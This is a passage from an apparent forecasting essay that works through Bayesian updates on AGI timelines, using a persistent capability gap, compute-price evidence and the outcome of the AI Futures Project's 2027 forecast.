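Forecasters should quantify the evidence from a persistent gap, because people tend to notice breakthroughs and overlook their absence. Suppose a gap has a 30% chance of surviving a hundredfold increase in computation if no further breakthrough is needed, and a 90% chance if several are. If the gap survives, the probability that no further breakthrough is needed falls from 20% to 8%, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 32% to 25%.

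Evidence from outside benchmarks is useful because it can mislead for different reasons than benchmark scores do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. That price should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. He warned that Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training computation might explain it.

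The outcome of the November forecast will also provide evidence within thirteen months. Suppose a forecaster thinks the AI Futures Project's view and a more sceptical one are equally likely to be right, and takes them to imply a 70% and a 20% chance, respectively, of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If the year ends without one, and without a deliberate slowdown, she should lower her probability that the project's view is right from 50% to 27%.
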